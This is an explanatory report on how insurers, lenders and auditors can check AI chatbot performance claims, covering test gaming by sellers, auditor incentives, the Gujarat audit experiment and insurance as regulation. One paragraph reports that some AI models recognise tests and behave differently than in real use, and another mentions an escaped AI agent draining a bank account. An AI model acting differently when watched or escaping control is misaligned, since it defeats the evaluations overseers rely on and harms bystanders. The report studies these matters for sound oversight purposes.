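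Releasing the best version isn't dishonest, and customers benefit if the versions really differ. But the winning score is too high on average, because luck helped that version win. For another $1,000, the insurer can correct this by testing the winner on 500 new conversations, where a 93% accurate chatbot would average 93%. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. An insurer would struggle to enforce rules like these, because it can't see the tests sellers run on their own computers.

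### Testing one chatbot and selling another

A seller can truthfully advertise "95% accurate" and "automates 70% of inquiries" even if its chatbot can't do both at once. Suppose the chatbot has a cautious setting that hands every doubtful inquiry to a person. Out of 1,000 inquiries, it answers 400 and gets 380 right (95%). On a less cautious setting, it answers 700 (70%) and gets 616 right (88%). The seller takes the accuracy figure from the first setting and the automation figure from the second.

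The insurer can require both figures to come from the same test and write the settings into the policy. But if each of the seller's twenty retailers chooses its own settings, twenty tests of 500 conversations each would take 333 hours to grade. Testing only the riskiest setting the software allows would be cheaper, but retailers that use safer settings would then pay for risks they don't take.

The seller can also switch to a cheaper model after the test. If its current model costs $40,000 a year and a weaker one costs $10,000, switching saves $30,000 a year. A scheduled retest may not catch this, since the seller can switch back for the day. If the seller uses the cheap model on 300 days of the year and the insurer looks up the model version used on two random days, the insurer has only about a 3% chance of missing the switch. This check costs very little once the insurer has access to the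 model supplier's records, but that access requires the seller's consent.

Public rankings may also list a different version of a model from the one customers can use. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the two were the same on Chatbot Arena.

Some AI models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A clean test may therefore understate the failure rate, and running more tests of the same kind won't fix that. It isn't clear how often this matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same, but also a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. Grading real conversations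 avoids the problem for ordinary mistakes. For rare and expensive ones, the insurer can rely more on limits outside the model, such as payment software that blocks large refunds whether or not the chatbot detects a test.

### Choosing what counts as right

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 of the chatbot's conversations and finds 860 right answers, 60 partly right, 30 wrong, and 50 conversations that the chatbot handed to a person. The seller can get very different accuracy figures from the same results.

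| Counting rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only right answers count | 86.0% |
| Partly right answers count too | 92.0% |
| Partly right answers count, and the seller leaves out handovers | 96.8% |
| Partly right answers and handovers both count | 97.0% |

Each rule is defensible. For instance, a retailer may be happy with a chatbot that hands over hard questions. The choice of rule becomes a problem when the seller makes it after seeing the results, or when the insurer sets a 95% target without asking which rule the seller used.

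A seller can also improve the product only in the way the test rewards. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with and without data from Chatbot Arena. When 70% of the training mix came from the site, the model's win rate on a test that closely follows the site's rankings rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The refund chatbot's seller might similarly train it to sound confident if the graders don't check its answers against the retailer's policy.

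The insurer should write the counting rule before the test and have two people grade part of the sample to see whether they agree. For a policy that pays when performance declines, the insurer should also measure the starting level itself, using the same kinds of questions as in later tests. None of this costs much, but the seller may resist if its advertised 97% falls to 86% under the insurer's rule.

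### Auditors who want to be hired again

The company under audit pays for most outside audits of algorithms, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a survey of published audits of AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor. A seller that can choose its auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one, and auditors are aware of this incentive.

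In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants complain that software vendors promise SOC 2 security reports within weeks or even hours, then refer customers to accounting firms willing to work at that speed. A director at Schellman says any five of these reports will differ only in the client's logo. Schellman sells slower audits and loses business to faster ones, so it has an interest in this complaint.

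IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. According to Inc., Delve disputes the accusations and says the reports look alike because they use standard industry templates. Templates could explain the similar wording but not fabricated evidence, if there was any.

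*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before auditors can join companies they have audited, and limits on selling other services to the same client. Limits on other services would be awkward for AIUC, which helps sellers prepare for its tests and arranges their insurance. These measures are cheap, but the seller would still choose and pay the auditor.

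### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when that changes comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The usual price was often less than the cost of measuring the pollution, which suggests that some auditors weren't measuring it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

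- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, nearly twice the usual price.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solids and droplets in smoke), but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

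The new rules made such false readings about 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the errors in the old reports came mainly from the auditors' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. More honest audits mattered most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties and accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

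The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They warn that the effect could fade if the engineers started colluding with the auditors. In 2015, Gujarat adopted a statewide rule that software assign auditors at random.

### What carries over to AI audits

The repeated measurements, which the researchers called backchecks, are the easiest part to copy. An insurer that repeats a random fifth of its auditors' tests at $1,000 each adds an average of $200 to the cost of each policy. For a 20% chance of a backcheck to make leniency unprofitable, getting caught must also cost the auditor more than five times what it gains from each lenient report.

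An insurer could also check whether many of the scores it already has only just pass. In Gujarat, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings under the old rules fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings did. If an insurer requires 95% accuracy and most sellers report between 95.0% and 95.5%, it should backcheck those sellers first.

Other parts of the experiment would be harder to reproduce. Graders may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was right, whereas engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney. The seller may also have changed the chatbot between the audit and the backcheck. Learning how a complicated product works takes time, so an insurer might have to assign an auditor for several years instead of one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for this reason in fields such as financial auditing.

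The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator had more power over the plants than an insurer has over a chatbot seller. The regulator could impose the new rules on every plant it chose, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. A chatbot seller that dislikes its assigned auditor can buy insurance elsewhere.

An AI audit, unlike a smoke measurement, can also share the product's blind spots. The auditor may use an AI model to grade answers, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that this overlap is likely if the grader and the product are built on the same foundation model. Suppose the seller's checks miss 10% of faults and the auditor's AI also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Using a different company's model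 should help, and so should having people grade part of the sample, though that costs more.

### Gaming or honest error

A seller can get an inflated score without meaning to. Its model supplier may have trained on the test questions, or an engineer may have picked the best of 20 versions without accounting for luck. The insurer doesn't need to know whether the seller inflated the score on purpose to set the price, because a 93% accurate chatbot costs it the same either way, but intent matters when it decides whether to correct the premium or stop doing business with the seller.

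Picking the best of many scores can produce errors that always favor the seller even when everyone is honest, so such errors don't prove cheating. Switching models the day before each retest and switching back the day after is stronger evidence. The insurer can also ask on its application form how many versions the seller tested, who chose the questions and which settings customers use. A seller that tested 20 versions and answers "one" has made a false statement, which may let the insurer cancel the policy. These questions cost almost nothing to ask, but they won't reveal contamination that the seller doesn't know about.

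### When a competitor skips the test

An insurer can impose some of these checks even if its competitors don't. Suppose half of sellers have a chatbot that is 95% accurate, half have one that is 93% accurate, and all want the policy that pays $10,000 for each bad month. An insurer that doesn't test has to charge the average cost, $28,500. Grading about 2,200 new conversations per seller would cost $4,400 and sort nearly all the sellers correctly. An insurer that tests can charge the better sellers $6,800, including the test, and win their business. Its competitor is left with the worse sellers, who cost $54,600 each, and discovers this within a year.

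This works much less well for rare, severe losses. For the earlier chatbot with a 1 in 200 chance each year of a $20 million claim, the fair annual premium is $100,000. A careless insurer that sells ten such policies at $30,000 each has about a 78% chance of going five years without a claim. During that time it looks more efficient than the careful insurer and takes customers from it.

| Countermeasure | Main cost | If a competitor waives it |
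|---|---|---|
| New questions and a retest of the final version | Grading | Still works where it saves more in claims than it costs |
| Coverage only for the version and settings in the policy | The seller must ask before making changes | Works for stable products, but sellers that update often may leave |
| A counting rule written by the insurer | The seller's advertised accuracy may fall | Fails if the seller mainly wants a number to advertise |
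| Unannounced checks of real conversations | Access to shoppers' messages | Often fails, since honest sellers may also object |
| Random auditors paid from a shared fund | Organizing the fund and giving up choice | Fails, because sellers can go where they choose their own auditor |

Even a careful insurer may test less than would be useful. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) presents a theoretical model of insurance for companies that keep people able to take over from AI. In the model, insurers do too few audits because they don't capture the value of the certification. If the chatbot passes a strict test, for example, its seller can use the result to win new retailers, but the insurer earns nothing from those sales. The paper suggests that insurers publish their standards and charge for certification.

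Reinsurers may be better able to stop insurers from competing by loosening their checks, because one reinsurer can require the same backchecks from every insurer it supports. Trout and colleagues also want industry bodies to accredit auditors and develop a common rating schedule for AI agents, like the one US insurers use for fire protection. A shared schedule would make it harder for a seller to find an insurer with an easy counting rule. But if every insurer used the same questions, a leak would spoil the test for all of them, so they would do better to share the rules and write their own questions.

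## Whether insurance and credit make sellers more accurate

Suppose an insurer tests the retailer's refund chatbot with new questions and finds that it is 93% accurate, not 95% as the seller claims. The seller can improve the chatbot or correct its advertising. It can also do neither and pay a higher premium, or buy a policy from an insurer that doesn't test.

The hope that insurance and credit will make sellers more accurate rests on four premises:

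- The insurer or lender loses money when a performance claim is false.
- It can tell a good product from a bad one.
- It charges more for the bad one, or turns it away.
- The seller needs the coverage or the loan enough to respond.

### How well the premises hold

Only insurers that cover performance guarantees lose money directly when a product is less accurate than guaranteed. Liability insurers and lenders have little reason to care whether a chatbot is 93% or 95% accurate.

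Telling AI products apart is harder. According to CSIS, insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. An insurer can judge a product much better by grading a random sample of its conversations, but this mainly measures average accuracy. Lenders can measure sales more easily than quality, though Builder.ai's lenders learned its true sales figure only after lending the money.

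Even an insurer that can spot the better product may not reward it by much. Suppose the chatbot's seller has a liability premium of $31,680 and could pay people $12,000 a year to review the chatbot's riskiest answers. Cyber insurers take at most 25% off for good security. A discount of that size would save the seller $7,920, which is less than the reviewers cost. Nuclear plants' premiums differ by up to about 40%, and a discount of that size would save $12,672, slightly more than the reviewers cost. Both percentages are maximums, so a typical seller would probably save less.

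Refusing coverage puts much more pressure on a seller than raising its premium, provided the seller can't do without insurance. Oil tankers, an example CSIS gives, need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. In 2012, sanctions by the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports plummeted. CSIS also says business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant coverage. If a retailer insists on coverage for AI errors and the insurer refuses to provide it, the chatbot's seller could lose a $240,000 contract. The seller may still get the contract if the retailer accepts any certificate of insurance without reading the exclusions.

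The largest AI companies need insurers least. OpenAI keeps operating even though its reported coverage is far smaller than the claims it faces. A large company can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive can hardly threaten to stop insuring its only customer, and it has little reason to tell its parent that a product is worse than advertised.

Sellers that need a loan may have to accept the lender's terms, though a startup can often raise money from equity investors instead. Pressure from a lender doesn't always improve the product. In the earlier covenant example, three retailers leave and the seller's cash flow falls to $1.08 million, below the $1.215 million its covenant requires. The seller could make up the $135,000 difference by laying off the people who test the chatbot. The bank's ratio would recover at once, but the chatbot's extra mistakes might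 not drive customers away until the next renewals.

There is some evidence that financial pressure makes companies careless. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. Bad management could cause both the low margins and the safety problems, so the studies don't prove that financial pressure is responsible. But they are a reason to doubt that a strict financial covenant also works as quality control.

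### Can insurers act as regulators?

Legal scholars have debated the insurance half of this question for years. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the best-known case for insurers. It argues that insurers can reduce carelessness, sometimes better than the government can, whereas economists usually treat insurance as a cause of carelessness.

*How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the Cato Institute's condensed version of the article, gives two reasons. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium and win customers. And once the customer has paid the premium, every loss the customer avoids saves the insurer money. A discount also leaves the choice to the customer, which a government rule usually doesn't. For example, car insurers often took 20% off the premium for drivers who fitted a device for tracking stolen cars. Drivers who could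 fit it cheaply would do so, and the rest could pay the full premium.

Product liability insurers come closest to checking performance claims. Ben-Shahar and Logue say these insurers collect detailed information on how a manufacturer designs, inspects and makes its products, and whether its suppliers guarantee the parts. A chatbot's equivalent of a part is its foundation model, which the supplier provides "as is". *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) identifies seven types of liability insurer activity that amount to regulation.

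Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers seldom make the world safer this way. Much of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance creates. In the earlier example of moral hazard, a fully insured seller drops its reviewers, and its chance of a costly miss rises from 5% to 25%. If the insurer then requires the seller to rehire them, the chance falls back to 5%. The insurer can truthfully say its requirement prevented four-fifths of the misses, but customers are no better off than if the seller had never bought insurance.

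Competition also discourages insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 helping a seller fix its chatbot, which cuts expected claims from $30,000 a year to $15,000. The insurer saves $15,000 in the first year and needs another $5,000 from the second year's savings to break even. But a competitor that spent nothing can now offer the seller a policy priced for the safer chatbot. The first insurer has to match that price or lose the customer, and either way it doesn't recover the remaining $5,000.

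Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be quite effective. This exception matters for AI because AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are all specialists, though it would matter more if they insured a larger share of the market.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) applies the same doubts to AI, mainly using evidence from cyber insurance. Companies had no duty to report most attacks, so insurers couldn't tell how often attacks happened. Attackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose so sharply that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers relied on questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up its safeguards, partly because brokers and customers disliked anything more intrusive. Most premiums therefore depended on revenue or industry, and under that system the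 chatbot's seller would save nothing on its premium by hiring reviewers.

These objections are weaker for average accuracy than for security. A reviewer can estimate how often a chatbot misstates the returns policy by grading 500 conversations this week, without waiting for anything like a cyberattack. Schwarcz and Wolff make a similar exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. The average performance of many AI products is probably closer to driverless car crashes than to cyberattacks in how easily it can be measured, although the insurer still has to decide that the grading is worth the money.

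### Ordinary failures and catastrophes

Trout proposes a way to predict when insurers will reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. He asks what would make an uninsured company take too little care, and then whether insurers have the tools and incentive to correct that. Insurers can't do much to improve a company that would have been careful anyway.

Trout sees a limited role for insurers in ordinary product failures, because customers harmed by a product can complain, pay less or leave, which already gives the company a reason to be careful. If one retailer cancels, the chatbot's seller loses $240,000 a year, about 30 times what it would save from the 25% discount on its liability premium.

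Catastrophes that strike outsiders are different because the victims can't punish the seller by leaving. If an escaped AI agent empties a stranger's bank account, the stranger has no subscription to cancel. A disaster may also be so rare that an optimistic founder ignores it, or that a manager expects to have moved on before it happens. With the earlier 1 in 200 chance each year of a $20 million claim, an uninsured company will probably see no cost for decades, but an insurer that charges a fair price will charge it $100,000 every year. Trout thinks insurers can help most with these risks because they make companies pay now for losses that may be far off.

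This argument is about harm, and a false performance claim can survive without causing much of it. Trout allows one exception relevant to such claims. Buyers who can't see how safe a product is get less safety than they would pay for, and an insurer can help by backing a warranty or certificate with its own money. As with the warranties discussed earlier, this works only if the insurer charges good and bad sellers differently. So insurers may be more useful for providing information about ordinary products than for improving them.

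Even when insurers could correct a company's carelessness, they may not bother. Trout expects more effort from specialists, mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) and insurers with little competition. Industry insiders told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. The largest standalone AI policy on offer has a limit half that size.

Trout would prefer to make a few developers of the most advanced models buy around $2 billion or more of coverage for specific catastrophes, and to bar them from using captives. He expects a mandate for small policies covering a wide range of AI companies to do little, if anything, for overall welfare. He works for AIUC, which sells coverage for ordinary AI agents, so his doubts about product failures don't obviously serve his employer, though a mandate could still bring AIUC business.

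Insurers would be most useful for the risks they understand least. In an example from Trout's own history of catastrophe insurance, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge before the September 11 attacks, which then cost them $32.5 billion. An insurer can't make a company more careful about a danger that neither has thought of. Trout replies that governments didn't foresee the attacks either, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size can discourage it from expanding a risky activity too quickly.

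### What history shows

The usual precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the electrical safety body that insurers founded in 1894. According to Trout and colleagues, its mark became a test of whether equipment was insurable, and legislators later wrote it into law. This is good evidence that insurers can set a standard an industry follows, but it doesn't show how many fires the standard prevented.

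Trout and colleagues give figures for some other cases. The last column of the table lists changes that could explain part of the improvement.

| Field | What insurers did | What improved | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory work | Sent inspectors and safety engineers | US injury rates fell by half from 1926 to 1945 | New liability laws and better machinery |
| Anesthesia | Pooled malpractice claims and cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed the resulting advice | Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s | Better monitoring equipment and drugs |
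| Cars | Paid for crash tests and published ratings | The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in 2010–2016 models than in 1995–1999 models | Federal safety rules |
| Nuclear power | Inspected plants and gave safer ones discounts | Serious incidents fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 | Stricter regulation |

Anesthesia is probably the most encouraging precedent for AI, because insurers used their claims to work out what was going wrong and then gave doctors discounts of 15% to 25% for fixing it. Deaths fell tenfold over two decades, and death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. But the fall in deaths is far too large to credit to the discounts, especially since operating rooms were getting better equipment at the same time.

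Nuclear insurance provides strong evidence that an insurer can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US plants, inspects and rates each one and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. The correlation doesn't show that the surcharges made any plant safer, since a well-run plant would get a good rating with or without them.

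Insurance may also make frequent, minor harm worse. Trout cites studies of pollution in which insurance reduced catastrophic accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but had a weak or even harmful effect on small, frequent releases. This is roughly what he would predict, and it gives little reason to expect that liability insurance will reduce a chatbot's everyday mistakes.

### Safer customers or safer companies

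Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and people draw opposite lessons from it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Both accounts can be true, because insurers can make a safeguard standard without knowing how much it helps.

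Defenders of cyber insurance also point to low loss ratios. The industry paid out only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers price cyber risk fairly well overall. He acknowledges that it is little evidence of whether they charge individual companies the right price, and that exclusions for catastrophes helped keep claims down. A loss ratio can also fall because customers are paying too much. If an insurer doubles its premiums and keeps the same customers, its loss ratio halves even if the number of attacks stays the same.

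The best cyber insurers have much lower loss ratios than the market, but this may be only because they chose safer customers. Suppose careful companies each have a 2% chance of a $1 million claim during the year, careless ones each have a 6% chance, and every policy costs $50,000. An insurer that accepts only careful companies would have an expected loss ratio of 40%, and one that accepts equal numbers of both kinds would have 80%, even if neither insurer made any customer safer.

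| | Accepts only careful companies | Accepts both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per policy | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss ratio | 40% | 80% |
| Claims prevented | None | None |

The 1,000 companies together still suffer an average of 40 attacks a year, whichever insurer they use. The first insurer is better at choosing customers, which keeps it solvent. Its selectiveness could also make companies safer if careless ones improved in order to qualify, but the loss ratio alone can't show whether any did.

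The survey of German businesses mentioned earlier is harder to dismiss, because cyber losses grew much more slowly at insured companies than across the economy. If insured companies had always been more careful by the same amount, their losses would have been lower throughout but should have grown at about the same rate. Insurers' requirements may explain the slower growth. It is also possible that the companies that bought insurance were already improving their security faster than everyone else.

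A US study of car insurance, cited by Trout, separated the two effects. Safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount, and they became 30% safer once monitoring began. An AI insurer could make the same comparison by measuring each seller's accuracy before and after monitoring starts. Randomly choosing some sellers to start a few months before others would be better still, because chatbots also improve when their suppliers release better models.

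### Accurate to whom?

People who say that insurance will improve AI may mean that products will get safer, that sellers will be more honest with insurers and lenders, or that sellers will be more honest with the public. Any one of these can happen without the others.

| What the seller does | Is the product better? | Does the insurer get a truer figure? | Does the public get a truer figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
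| Hires people to check risky answers | Yes | No change | No change |
| Reports 93% to the insurer but advertises 95% | No | Yes | No |
| Deletes "95% accurate" from its website | No | No change | No, although it loses a false one |
| Publishes the insurer's test result | Not directly | No change | Yes |

Basing premiums on accuracy can make sellers less honest with insurers. A seller gains nothing by exaggerating its accuracy when every seller is charged the same premium. But if the insurer charges much more for 93% accuracy than for 95%, exaggerating can be profitable, as the earlier calculation for application forms showed. An insurer that wants to reward accuracy therefore has to measure it.

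Loan covenants have the same effect, because a borrower that is about to breach one has more reason to invent sales.

A liability insurer may well want the seller to say less in public. If shoppers or retailers could sue over the words "95% accurate", the easiest way to reduce the risk is to delete them or add a disclaimer that few people will read. Schwarcz and Wolff found something similar in cyber insurance. After an attack, the lawyers that insurers supplied sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, for fear that the other side would use the information in court. This made the customer harder to sue but did not improve its security. An AIUC employee, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, treated it as an open question whether AI insurers would do the same.

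Fear of lawsuits can also discourage testing. If a retailer sued, its lawyers would benefit greatly from records showing that the seller knew its chatbot was 93% accurate while advertising 95%. A cautious seller would correct the advertisement, but some might cynically avoid measuring the chatbot's accuracy at all.

### Do confidential files help anyone else?

If the insurer learns that the chatbot is 93% accurate, it can charge the right premium without publishing the test. The next retailer will still see "95% accurate" on the seller's website, perhaps beside a badge saying that the product is insured, which may make the false figure more convincing. Lenders' files don't help others much either. A bank might receive a monthly report showing that a seller is losing customers, but a retailer about to sign a contract with that seller won't see it.

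A file can help other people indirectly if the insurer makes the seller improve the product. Insurers can also pool their files without revealing whose they are, as malpractice insurers did for anesthesia. If ten AI insurers found that chatbots often failed after a particular kind of model update, they could warn every seller. Such warnings would improve safety a lot, but a retailer still wouldn't know whether a particular seller's 95% claim is true.

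Car insurers went further and published crash ratings for each model. They could do this because they mostly insure drivers rather than carmakers, so a carmaker that gets a bad rating can't punish them by canceling its policy. Publishing ratings would be much more awkward for an AI insurer whose customer is the chatbot's seller, since a bad score would hurt that customer and probably drive it to a competitor.

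An insurer that covers retailers has better reasons to publish chatbots' error rates. Suppose it insures 500 retailers that use ten different chatbots, and the worst chatbot causes three times as many claims as the best. If the insurer publishes the error rates, some retailers will switch to a better chatbot, and it will pay out less in claims. Competing insurers would benefit too, so they might have to share the cost of the tests, as car insurers do with crash tests. Chatbot sellers would then have to improve their products or lose business, even if they had never bought insurance.

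Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government collect the information. They praise a 2025 California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. They also argue that the United States could have required reports of cyberattacks twenty years earlier if it hadn't left the job to insurers. Reports of serious incidents would give insurers better data on rare failures, though they wouldn't show how accurate an ordinary chatbot is.

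### When the seller can't pay or the victim can't sue

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a startup worth $1 million sells a chatbot with a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. The average harm is $100,000 a year, but the startup can lose no more than it owns, so its own average loss is only $5,000. A safeguard that costs $30,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent an average of $50,000 of harm a year but save the startup only $2,500, so the startup has no financial reason to buy it.

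Insurance could correct this. If the startup had to carry $20 million of coverage at a fair price, installing the safeguard would cut its premium from $100,000 to $50,000 a year and leave it $20,000 a year better off. But the startup wouldn't choose to pay $100,000 a year for insurance that mostly protects other people, so a customer or a law has to require it. Trout cites evidence from oil and gas drilling that such requirements can improve outcomes.

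The amount of coverage matters too. With a $5 million policy, the safeguard would save the startup only $12,500 in premium, so the startup would go without it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an extreme case, an AI disaster that kills a million people. It would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible policy, so an even worse disaster would cost the developer nothing more.

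Liability insurance also gives sellers no reason to prevent harm that nobody can sue over. Comments on a draft California report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), warn that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others unless the law makes them liable. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments, but the opinions are the authors' own. Trout makes a similar point about harm spread thinly over many people or that nobody can trace to its cause. Insurers also struggle with harm that takes decades to appear, because the company responsible may no longer exist when the claims arrive.

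Small losses can have the same effect even when the victims have a legal claim. Suppose the chatbot wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds of $20 each, so the retailer keeps $200,000 that it owes shoppers. Few people will go to court over $20, so unless a lawyer brings a class action, the liability insurer pays nothing and has no reason to raise the premium. The bank that lent to the chatbot's seller may see only a satisfied retailer that renews its contract. The refusals could count as errors under a performance guarantee, but the guarantee would pay the retailer, which already has the shoppers' money.
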